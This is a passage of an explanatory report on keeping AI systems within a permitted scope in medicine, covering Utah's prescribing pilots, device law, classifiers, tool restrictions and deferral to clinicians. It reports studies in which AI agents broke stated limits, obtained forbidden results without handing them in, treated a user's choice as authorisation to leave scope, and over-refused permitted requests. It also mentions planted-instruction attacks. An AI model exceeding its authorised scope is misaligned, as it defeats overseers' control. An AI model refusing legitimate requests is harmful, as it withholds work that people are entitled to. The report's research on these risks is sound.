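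ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, though Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. Yet the company's public list of medicines, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, describes the chatbot as having authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement may eventually allow this, but a patient could easily think the service already worked this way.

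The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. In late November, the office's questions and answers still described the pilot in the present tense and said that any continuation would need a decision, but did not record one. As a result of the dispute, the medical board now has a working group on AI that comments on proposals for newer pilots before the state approves them.

### Nolla Health's shorter list

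The state then let an AI system write first prescriptions, in a Nolla Health pilot for acne that began in October 2026. The system looks at photographs of the patient's face, asks structured questions and chooses a treatment. This is harder than renewing a prescription, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis. But the possible harm is much smaller, because the system can prescribe only a few mild topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

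Nolla's permission also explicitly prohibits the system from prescribing tablets, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. The system must turn away or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Nolla's task is broader than Doctronic's, but its list of drugs is much shorter. Its scope is easier to test, because one condition and a handful of creams produce far fewer combinations than Doctronic's 190 medicines and all the illnesses they treat.

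Public descriptions of the review stages disagree. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians then check the prescriptions of 500 patients daily after the system has issued them, and a weekly sample follows. The state's questions and answers describe approval by two independent physicians, then weekly reviews, then monthly samples of at least 10 per cent. In the state's account, the pilot can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time and the system has missed none of the cases it must refuse. The second condition is more useful here because it tests the limit on the system's scope separately from the quality of its prescriptions.

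The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), seems to reflect lessons from the Doctronic dispute. Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to remove the first clause and to stop applying the cap to renewals. The Nolla contract forbids such disclaimers from the outset. A company that has to pay for harm its system causes has a stronger reason to keep the system within its limits.

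Neither permission settles whether these products also need federal approval. Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not the federal law on medical devices. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. Doctronic's executives regard their chatbot as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

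### Scope by intended purpose

Utah decided what Doctronic could do, but under device law a manufacturer writes its product's intended purpose and must then produce evidence that the product is safe and effective for it. A narrow purpose needs less evidence, so the manufacturer has a reason to claim less in the official documents than in its advertising.

EU and US rules are meant to prevent this by covering more than the label. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation together. Under the FDA's rules, intended use depends on the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, which the agency can infer from their statements, the product's design or the way they sell it. A chatbot whose terms call it "educational" could therefore count as a diagnostic device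 if its advertisements promise a diagnosis.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took up the problem in February 2026, at a workshop on the wording that signals a medical purpose. The workshop was part of its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory questions with the makers of AI devices. The MHRA's general guidance on software had already listed some words that can count towards a finding of medical purpose, including "detects", "diagnose", "interpret", "calculates" and "monitors". Such a list is less useful for a language model than for a conventional program that does one thing, because the model may interpret a symptom when a user asks it to, even if its maker has never used the word "interpret".

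The workshop found it unclear what counts as "direct diagnosis". British rules put software that allows direct diagnosis in a higher risk class, where an independent body must assess it, while the makers of many lower-risk products can certify their own. Older European guidance counts a diagnosis as direct if the device makes it alone or supplies the decisive information. That test works for a program that measures a heart rhythm, but when a model summarises a long consultation and leaves out one symptom, it is much harder to tell whether the summary was decisive.

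The two companies used as cases were TORTUS, which makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, and Numan, an online clinic that treats obesity and other conditions. A drafting tool stays close to clerical work as long as it records what people said. If it adds a likely diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it is also interpreting. A similar problem arises when a patient on weight-loss drugs asks an AI assistant whether severe stomach pain is normal, because even a reassuring general answer may determine whether the patient sees a doctor.

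The workshop also concluded that disclaimers are not enough to keep a product outside device law. Under the law's definition of purpose, a line such as "not medical advice" is only one of the manufacturer's statements, and the regulator can weigh it against the others. So the invented clinic's supplier could not make its assistant a scheduling tool by calling it one while advertising how well it explains test results. To rely on a narrow purpose, the supplier would have to make the assistant decline requests outside that purpose.

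A customer can also change a product's purpose after buying it. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. For example, a European clinic might buy a general assistant and set it up to recommend doses. If that use makes the assistant a medical device that needs independent assessment, it counts as high-risk and the clinic becomes its provider, with duties that include risk management and technical documentation. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, so when the clinic would have to meet them depends on the kind of system.

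The same article normally requires the original supplier to help the new provider with information and technical access, but the supplier need not hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier therefore has a good reason to write "not for dosing decisions" into its terms, even if it does nothing to stop customers from using the product that way. This exclusion moves responsibility to the customer, but it protects patients only if the customer obeys it.

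### Drafting choices

The clinic could exclude dose changes and drug-interaction questions by prohibiting them or by limiting the system to a list of the other three subtasks. As with Garfield, only the list would also exclude unforeseen requests, such as one for a letter certifying fitness to fly.

Utah gave Doctronic both a list of permitted drugs and a ban on controlled substances. The chatbot may renew prescriptions only for listed drugs, so the ban currently excludes nothing extra unless a controlled substance is on the list. Its main effect is on later changes, because nobody can add a controlled substance without also rewriting the ban. Such a ban is worth adding to a permitted list for the few things the operator never wants a hurried amendment to allow.

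Naming individual items is clearer than naming a class, but it leaves out closely related ones, as the bleeding questions left out ticagrelor. A class name can cover too much. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide and "the antiarrhythmic class more broadly". Under a common classification, that class includes beta blockers and some other drugs that many people would take for high blood pressure under the list's terms, so a literal reading would remove far more than the office probably meant. The safest wording describes the class to explain the rule, then lists every item it covers.

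The drafter must also choose whether the rule tests the incoming request, the outgoing answer or the person concerned.

| The rule tests | Example from Utah | The clinic's version | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | The drug on the bottle must be on Doctronic's list | Decline any message that asks for a change of dose | The patient asks for the change indirectly |
| The output | Doctronic's chatbot may not modify a treatment plan | Block any reply that gives a dose different from the one on record | The reply implies a new dose without stating a number |
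| The user | Nolla's patients must be adults | Give no dose advice about patients under 18 | A parent writes from their own account |

An input test lets the system decline before it writes anything, but the test has to recognise the request. A patient might write, "I've been taking two a day since Monday, please renew." A rule against requests for dose changes could miss this message because it asks for a renewal. If the assistant then confirmed two tablets a day, an output test would catch the mistake by comparing the reply with the record. When an excluded subtask can arrive in many forms but ends in a recognisable action, it is usually better to apply the rule to the output. For drug interactions, the clinic has to recognise the question instead, because the dangerous answer may be a simple "yes, that's fine".

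Some tests rely on the system they are supposed to restrain, even though they look objective. Nolla must exclude patients whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. If the system scores the photographs itself and rates a severe case too low, the patient stays within scope. Doctronic's duty to hand over complex cases has the same weakness. Limits based on age, a drug's name or a recorded dose are harder to get wrong, because ordinary software can check them against a source outside the model.

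A contract should also specify who can change the limits. Doctronic's contract allows the head of the AI office to amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, although another clause requires both parties to sign any modification. Nolla's requires every party, including the division, to sign any change. The clinic could copy the stricter version by requiring its medical lead's signature for any addition to the permitted list and for any new model from the supplier.

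## Making the system keep to its permitted scope

Excluding a subtask in a contract doesn't stop an AI system from doing it, so the clinic still has to enforce the exclusion. It has four main options: tell patients about the limits, instruct the model to respect them, have a separate program check requests and replies, or withhold the tools, data or authority that the subtask needs. Each method is usually stronger than the one before it and takes more work to set up.

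### Notices to users

A notice above the message box could say that the assistant doesn't handle dose changes and give the nurse's number. It would take almost no effort to add and would save some patients a wasted message. But a patient who overlooks it can still send a request, and the notice doesn't change how the assistant handles that request.

Participants in the MHRA's workshop thought disclaimers too weak to keep a product outside device law, and disclaimers also seem too weak to change behaviour. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose language models for health decisions, despite the models' warnings against clinical use. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, similarly argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, has an intended use but no real safeguards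 against other uses.

### Instructions to the model

The operator can write the limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This takes minutes and needs no extra software, but an instruction only makes a refusal more likely, so the model can still answer a request that falls outside the limit.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could stop GPT-4 and Llama-3 from acting as medical devices. Under FDA guidance, software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment direction counts as a device, so each chat began with a prompt that forbade such output. The researchers asked about preventive care and about an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, in five clinical settings, and repeated each one five times. Both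 models' final answers on preventive care followed the rule, but in the emergencies GPT-4 broke it in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13 of 25. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not lower the overall rates.

These models date from 2024, but the study also shows a problem with the rule itself. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, and some of it, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is what any bystander should do. (Their list does include aspirin for a stroke, which doctors normally withhold until a scan rules out bleeding.) A model that obeyed the instruction would have withheld help from a dying person. An exclusion therefore needs to specify what the system should do in an emergency. The clinic's system, for example, might tell the patient to call an ambulance.

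In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured obedience on a much larger scale. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each with a single purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments, and ran them on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The out-of-scope questions were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions. For each assistant, another model rewrote these questions to look like part of that assistant's job while keeping the same answers. The researchers also asked each assistant 50 in-scope questions.

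The paper's introduction says that models failed to refuse an average of 12 per cent of the plain questions and 71 per cent of the disguised ones, but the results table doesn't support this. The 12 per cent is an average for three large models. Their refusal rate fell by 71 percentage points when the questions were disguised, so they failed to refuse 83 per cent of the disguised questions. Across the 12 models in the main comparison, the failure rates in English were 30 per cent for plain questions and 74 per cent for disguised ones.

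The researchers combined the results into one score:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which is low if either number is low. A model that accepts everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. The largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99 per cent of in-scope questions and refused 99 per cent of the plain and 29 per cent of the disguised ones, so R is 64 and the score is 78. Mistral 24B scored 80, but it refused 76 per cent of the disguised questions and 27 per cent of the in-scope ones. These two models would cause different problems, so an operator should look at the separate rates.

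Lei and colleagues suspected that a question placed just before the answer weakens the model's adherence to rules it read earlier, so they added a reminder after the question. One version told the model to go back to the system prompt. With it, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85 per cent of disguised questions instead of 4 per cent and still accepted 98 per cent of in-scope ones, which raised its score from 54 to 95. A second version, which asked the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding, raised the score from 54 to 77. But the first reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 74 to 37 per cent.

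One lapse also made others more likely. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused almost every plain out-of-scope question, but only 53 per cent of them after it had answered a single disguised one. The clinic could limit this effect by starting a fresh conversation after any breach it detects.

Newer models have superseded these, and the leading closed models of 2025 already did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 99 per cent of both kinds of question and Claude Opus 4.1 about 95 per cent, though GPT-5 refused only 63 per cent of the disguised ones. High scores on this test may not carry over to the clinic, because an exam question has little to do with booking appointments, while a request for a dose change looks much like a request for a renewal. On the other hand, few patients deliberately disguise what they want.

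### Limits under pressure to finish a task

Using instructions to keep a system within its scope is harder when the system is an agent, which pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in penetration testing, where a client authorises a tester to attack some of its systems and puts the rest off limits. It used 30 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, without changing who owned any ticket. Only a change of ownership would reveal the ticket's secret code, so the correct behaviour was to try the permitted methods and then stop.

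Eight models each made 180 attempts under a limit. In 227 of the 1,440 attempts, the agent handed in the code, which proved that it had broken the limit. A separate AI judge read the logs of the other attempts and found 331 more violations, including 46 in which the agent had obtained the code but not handed it in. Checking only the final results would have missed 59% of the violations found.

The table shows how often six of the models completed the tasks when nothing was off limits, and how often they stayed within the limit when there was one.

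| Model | Completed the task with no limit | Stayed within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 65% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 76% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 87% |

Trinity had the best adherence and Sonnet the worst. Trinity's result partly reflects its weakness, because an agent that can't reach a limit rarely crosses it. Among the capable models, Opus was better than Sonnet at the tasks and also stayed within the limit twice as often. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's general ability whether it will stay within a limit.

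Caldwell and colleagues call their violation rates an upper bound because every task forced a choice between failing and breaking the rule, whereas in ordinary work an agent can usually reach its goal by a permitted route. The judge was also too strict. When a human expert checked 50 of the attempts it had flagged, only 36 were real violations, and correcting for this raises Trinity's adherence to 96 per cent and Sonnet's to 38 per cent. The tasks also looked like a hacking contest, so the models may have guessed they were being tested, which could have made them either more careful or less. The upper bound is limited reassurance for the clinic, because its assistant will sometimes face the same forced choice, for example when a patient wants a higher dose and nothing within the permitted scope will satisfy them.

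Overall, stating limits formally made little difference to how often models broke them. The researchers gave each limit both as a casual message and as a formal brief listing what was in and out of scope, and the violation rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. Opus broke the limit 11 points more often under the casual version, but some other models broke it more often under the formal one, and 30 tasks are too few to settle the effect on any one model. Precise wording is still useful because it lets people agree on what counts as a breach.

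Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that an agent stays in scope either. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in 20 pairs by experience and gave each person eight hours to test an identical isolated network. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 went outside the authorised scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions, and the group without it took 8. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505, but without those four and their partners, 11 of the 16 people with AI still went out of scope, compared with 2 of the 16 without it.

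The AI-assisted group may have taken more out-of-scope actions partly because it did more work, which gave it more chances to stray. Its members averaged 15.3 valid security findings each, compared with 5.6 for the others. But the group had less than three times as many findings and about sixty times as many out-of-scope actions, so the amount of work probably isn't the whole explanation.

In one logged run, the agent found a network outside its permitted scope and tested it without asking. In another, the agent proposed an out-of-scope network as one of several options, and the participant picked it. The agent treated that choice as authorisation and continued even after noticing that the original scope did not include the network. A nurse who approves the assistant's suggestions one after another could unintentionally widen its scope in the same way.

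Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience. Of the 60 who mostly gave the AI a whole goal to pursue, 43 per cent listed straying beyond the scope or safety limits among their most frequent problems. Only 1 of the 18 who used it for small pieces of work did. The experiment used one network and one fairly cheap model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the survey covered many tools and its results were consistent with the experiment's.

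In 210 tasks from fields including healthcare and finance, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that violations built up as runs got longer. Most violations involved accessing data or passing information between agents. An agent could give a correct and harmless answer after opening records it had no right to see. If the clinic's assistant can look things up, the clinic has to inspect what the assistant opened as well as what it wrote.

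### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a program, separate from the assistant, that scores each request or reply and blocks those that seem to fall under an exclusion. The operator can test it and adjust its blocking threshold without changing the assistant.

The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) uses a simple scope check. Software converts the user's question and the passages it has retrieved from railway documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the average similarity between the question and the passages is below 0.3, the system rejects the question. A second check, with a threshold of 0.5, applies after the model has written its answer. This approach can stop an engineering assistant from answering questions about unrelated subjects such as cookery, but it would be little use for separating dose changes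 from prescription renewals, since both kinds of message mention the same drugs.

Making that distinction requires a classifier trained on labelled examples, and collecting those examples takes the most effort. The classifier usually adds little delay. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), the full set of checks took less than 120 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases. The paper's classifier missed 2.0 per cent of the inputs it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 2.7 per cent of the rest.

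Ready-made classifiers may not recognise the operator's own exclusions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content. It caught 85 per cent of one set of violations while blocking 9 per cent of legitimate cases. On a second set, in which attackers had planted instructions in material that an agent reads, it caught only 54 per cent, with about the same false-alarm rate. A polite question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin contains nothing harmful, so such a classifier would probably let it through even if the operator had excluded such questions.

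Purpose-built classifiers can be far more accurate than a general model with no special preparation. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), the general model missed 15 per cent of violations and wrongly blocked 36 per cent of legitimate requests, while the purpose-built system missed 1.6 per cent and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. The test requests came from the domain the system was designed for, so the clinic's classifier will probably make more mistakes when patients start asking about something new.

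A classifier can also fail because it has too little information. *ScopeJudge* (2026) covers judges that check each action a penetration-testing agent proposes before the action takes effect. To enforce the scope, a judge needed the user's request as well as a fixed policy. The clinic's check for drug interactions would need the patient's question for the same reason.

The clinic should also hold back each reply until the output check has finished. In four of the preventive-care answers that Weissman and colleagues collected, Llama-3 began to give forbidden advice before an apology replaced it. An output check had probably caught the advice, but only after the user had seen it.

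### Leakage against over-refusal

Making any of these controls stricter usually reduces leakage of excluded requests but increases over-refusal of permitted ones. Lei and colleagues' reminders show how much the increase in over-refusal can vary for a given reduction in leakage. The leakage figures in this table are for disguised questions.

| Model and instructions | Leakage | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
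| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, system prompt only | 63% | 3% |
| With a request to simplify the question first | 29% | 18% |
| With a reminder of the rules | 6% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, system prompt only | 96% | 0.4% |
| With a request to simplify the question first | 63% | 9% |
| With a reminder of the rules | 15% | 2% |

Reminding Llama of its rules made it refuse very little legitimate work, but the same reminder made Gemini refuse almost half. Measuring only unsafe completions or only over-refusals is of little use, so *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, reports both for each of 13 models.

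Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because permitted requests usually far outnumber excluded ones. The clinic receives 9,500 permitted and 500 excluded requests a month, so one percentage point of over-refusal blocks 95 permitted requests, while one point of leakage lets through 5 excluded ones. At the transport classifier's error rates, the clinic would let through 10 excluded requests and wrongly block about 257 permitted ones. About a third of the messages it blocked would be ones the assistant should have answered. With Llama Guard's better result, it would let through 75 and wrongly block 855.

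The clinic can reduce these numbers without a better classifier. If patients book appointments through a form that accepts only a date and a doctor, those 5,000 requests needn't pass through the classifier, and the wrongly blocked messages fall from 257 to about 122. The clinic can also send blocked messages to the nurse instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm causes a delay and takes some staff time. It can set a stricter threshold for drug interactions than for dose changes, since each leaked question about interactions does five times as much harm on average.

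Measuring leakage requires a separate check. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives out-of-scope advice its own category of tests and counts it as a failure even when the advice is technically correct. A reviewer who grades replies only for accuracy would pass a correct answer to a question that the assistant should not have answered. The clinic receives 500 excluded requests each month, which gives it plenty of plain examples to test with. If none of them gets through, leakage is probably below 0.6 per cent, by the rule of three. The clinic would need a separate test for indirect requests, which are rarer and more likely to get through.

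### Removing the tool, data or authority

The strongest method is to make the excluded action impossible. The clinic could give the assistant an account in the records system that can reissue existing prescriptions but can't change the dose. A patient might then persuade the assistant to agree to a higher dose, but the assistant couldn't prescribe it. Garfield's £10,000 limit works the same way, since ordinary code enforces it. Yu and colleagues recommend similar controls for penetration testing, such as checking each action against a list of authorised targets and routing the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks access to any other target.

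*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits reduce coding agents' performance. It tested 12 agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict security policy. The policy confined network access to a fixed list of addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced the policy, so the agents could not use persuasion to get around it.

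Each agent's completion rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16 and 167 per cent. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible, which alone could account for up to 8 points of the drop. In another 32, the standard solution no longer worked and the researchers had to write one that complied with the policy. An operator that removes a tool may therefore also lose permitted work that depended on it.

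The agents also wasted effort, because nobody had told them about the restrictions and they discovered each one only when an action failed. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Few agents stopped early. Instructions describing the restrictions might have prevented some of this, though the study didn't test this. An operator that removes a tool should probably still tell the model that the tool is missing and what to do instead.

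Removal fails if the permissions are wrong or the agent has another route to the same result. It also can't exclude a subtask that consists only of words. The assistant needs no tool to tell a patient that two drugs are safe together, because it can answer from its training. Hiding the patient's list of medicines wouldn't help, since the patient can type the names, and the assistant needs the list for renewals anyway. Similarly, using an account that can't change prescriptions doesn't stop the assistant from telling a patient to take two tablets instead of one.

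For renewals, the clinic can still stop the assistant from writing freely. The assistant could choose from a few approved replies, and ordinary code could fill in the drug and dose from the record. This would keep a new dose out of those replies however the patient phrased the request, but the service would be stiffer and less helpful. The assistant needs free text to explain test results, so it could still answer a question about drug interactions there. To exclude those questions, the clinic has to rely on a classifier that reads both the question and the reply, backed by an instruction to the model, and accept that some requests will get through.

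## Who does the excluded work, and how well

If a clinic excludes dose changes and drug-interaction questions from its AI assistant's scope, the assistant's record will improve whatever happens to the patients who ask about them. To find out whether patients are safer overall, the clinic has to add up the assistant's errors on permitted work, its errors on excluded requests that it answers anyway, and the errors of whoever handles the other excluded requests.

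For each subtask, let n be the number of requests a month, w the severity weight, a the assistant's error rate, h the error rate of the people who take over and λ the leakage. Then:

total harm = Σ n × w × a (permitted subtasks) + Σ n × w × [λ × a + (1 − λ) × h] (excluded subtasks)

Suppose staff get 5 per cent of dose changes and 10 per cent of drug-interaction questions wrong, while the assistant gets 10 per cent and 25 per cent wrong.

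| Arrangement | Harm from permitted work | Harm from the assistant on the two risky subtasks | Harm from staff | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 145 | 900 | 0 | 1,045 |
| Exclusion, no leakage | 145 | 0 | 400 | 545 |
| Exclusion, 20% leakage | 145 | 180 | 320 | 645 |
| Exclusion, no leakage, staff err twice as often | 145 | 0 | 800 | 945 |

With no leakage, total harm falls by 48 per cent, not by the 86 per cent that the assistant's own record would show.

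Excluding a subtask reduces harm by n × w × (1 − λ) × (a − h). Leakage shrinks this reduction but can't turn it into an increase. Exclusion increases harm only when h is greater than a, meaning the people who take over do worse than the assistant. The assistant misexplains 2 per cent of test results, so if staff misexplained 4 per cent, excluding that subtask would double its harm.

Few clinics know h, because they don't grade the nurse's answers. The clinic could have a nurse answer the same sample of messages as the assistant, then have a clinician grade both sets blind. If the nurse got 10 of 100 drug-interaction questions wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the nurse's error rate would run from about 5 to 18 per cent. The assistant's interval runs from 17 to 35 per cent, so one month of questions would be enough to show that the nurse does better. For dose changes, 100 messages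 would be too few to distinguish an error rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but a full month's 400 would probably be enough.

### Learning to defer

The same comparison can decide who handles each individual case. Ordinary abstention charges a fixed penalty for declining, as if every declined case turned out equally well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the loss that the person would incur on the case. They called the method learning to defer. If s is 1 when the system hands a case over and 0 when it answers, the training minimises the sum over all cases of

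(1 − s) × (system's loss) + s × (person's loss)

If the person's loss is the same on every case, the method provably reduces to ordinary abstention with a suitable penalty. It differs from abstention when the person is better at some cases than others. For example, suppose a system that detects melanoma is unreliable on tumours without pigment. An abstaining system would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the system should answer itself.

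Chow's rule changes accordingly. If c is the cost of declining and e the cost of an error, the nurse's possible error adds h × e to c, and the confidence threshold for answering becomes

1 − c/e − h

For the clinic's dose changes, the threshold was 0.9 when the clinic ignored the nurse's mistakes. It falls to 0.85 if the nurse errs 5 per cent of the time, and to 0.7 for a kind of message on which the nurse errs 20 per cent of the time.

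Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when consulting the expert carries no extra penalty, a system should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. They also found a practical way to train a system to follow this rule, which is to add "defer" to its possible answers and encourage that answer only on examples the expert got right.

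An operator might instead train the system alone, estimate how often the expert is right, and compare the expert's accuracy with the system's. Mozannar and Sontag showed how this can fail when the system is too simple to learn everything. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple system trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If its training takes the expert into account, it can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

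Joint training needs a model the operator can retrain and a record of the expert's decisions on many cases. Such records are scarce, so Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts for their chest X-ray tests. These experiments show that the method works when the expert behaves as the simulation assumes.

### CoDoC and what followed

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system in which researchers at Google and DeepMind adapted the idea to medical AI products that a hospital can't retrain. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC doesn't use the medical image. It uses the AI's confidence scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses from past cases to estimate at which scores the clinician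 was more often right than the AI. It typically accepts the AI's verdict when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in between.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British breast screening, two people read each scan, and an arbitration process can settle disagreements. Compared with that standard, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25 per cent while finding as many cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. (The specificities in its results table, 96.1 and 96.9 per cent, imply a cut in false alarms nearer 20 per cent.)

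For tuberculosis screening, deferring cases with CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5 to 15 per cent with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral strategy could have significantly improved results with the other two. Deferral works only if the person is right on many of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and if the confidence score helps to identify those cases.

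*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), DeepMind's announcement of the research, described it as "purely theoretical". The clinicians' opinions came from old records, so the calculation assumed that doctors would judge a case the same way if an AI system had referred it to them.

Later work on Google's mammography AI suggests how much that assumption can matter, although it tested a different arrangement, with the AI replacing the second reader. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this arrangement with the records of 115,973 women. At the centres that arbitrate all recalls, one human and the AI together flagged 17.7 per cent more cancers before arbitration than two humans did.

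Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then had 22 readers arbitrate cases from two of the screening centres. Most of the gain disappeared. The detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Before arbitration, the human-AI pair had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors originally found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. After arbitration, fewer than a tenth were still flagged.

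The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Some of those decisions were reasonable given the evidence the arbitrators had. Experts had marked the cancer's true location for 84 of the women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these cases, but in 24 it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

Work also shifted from ordinary reading to arbitration. Ordinary readings halved, while arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, total reading time still falls by 40 per cent. But not everyone who reads scans also arbitrates, so the senior staff who do could end up busier.

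### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on sorting work by risk comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

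| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reading counts in ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* amount to a 44 per cent cut. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate is the best test of whether reading fewer scans twice did harm. It was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20 per cent, so the trial shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse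 on this measure but does not prove that it was better.

The trial supports moving human effort from low-risk cases to high-risk ones. It doesn't show that an AI can safely handle the low-risk cases alone, because a radiologist read every scan. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting, since the AI helped radiologists find cancers too.

The AI also sorted scans by the chance that the woman had cancer, rather than the chance that the AI was wrong. If the AI missed a tumour, the scan would get a low score and only one reader. The closest equivalent at the clinic would be for one nurse to check every reply and a second to check those about dose changes. That would take far more staff time than excluding dose changes.

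### Whether people do worse on what is left

An old objection to dividing work this way is that it leaves people with the hardest part and takes away the practice they need to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial control rooms, where she argued that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to step in when something abnormal happens. That is when the operator most needs skill, but skill fades without use. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies in three fields, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

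Bainbridge's paper is an argument about process control, not a measurement, and it applies only partly to exclusion. The operator she describes rarely does the hard task, but the clinic's nurse would handle all dose changes and so get more practice at them. The nurse would lose practice at the permitted work, such as renewals, which matters if the assistant breaks down and 9,500 requests a month come back to the staff. The nurse might also become worse at spotting an unusual request after seeing few ordinary ones.

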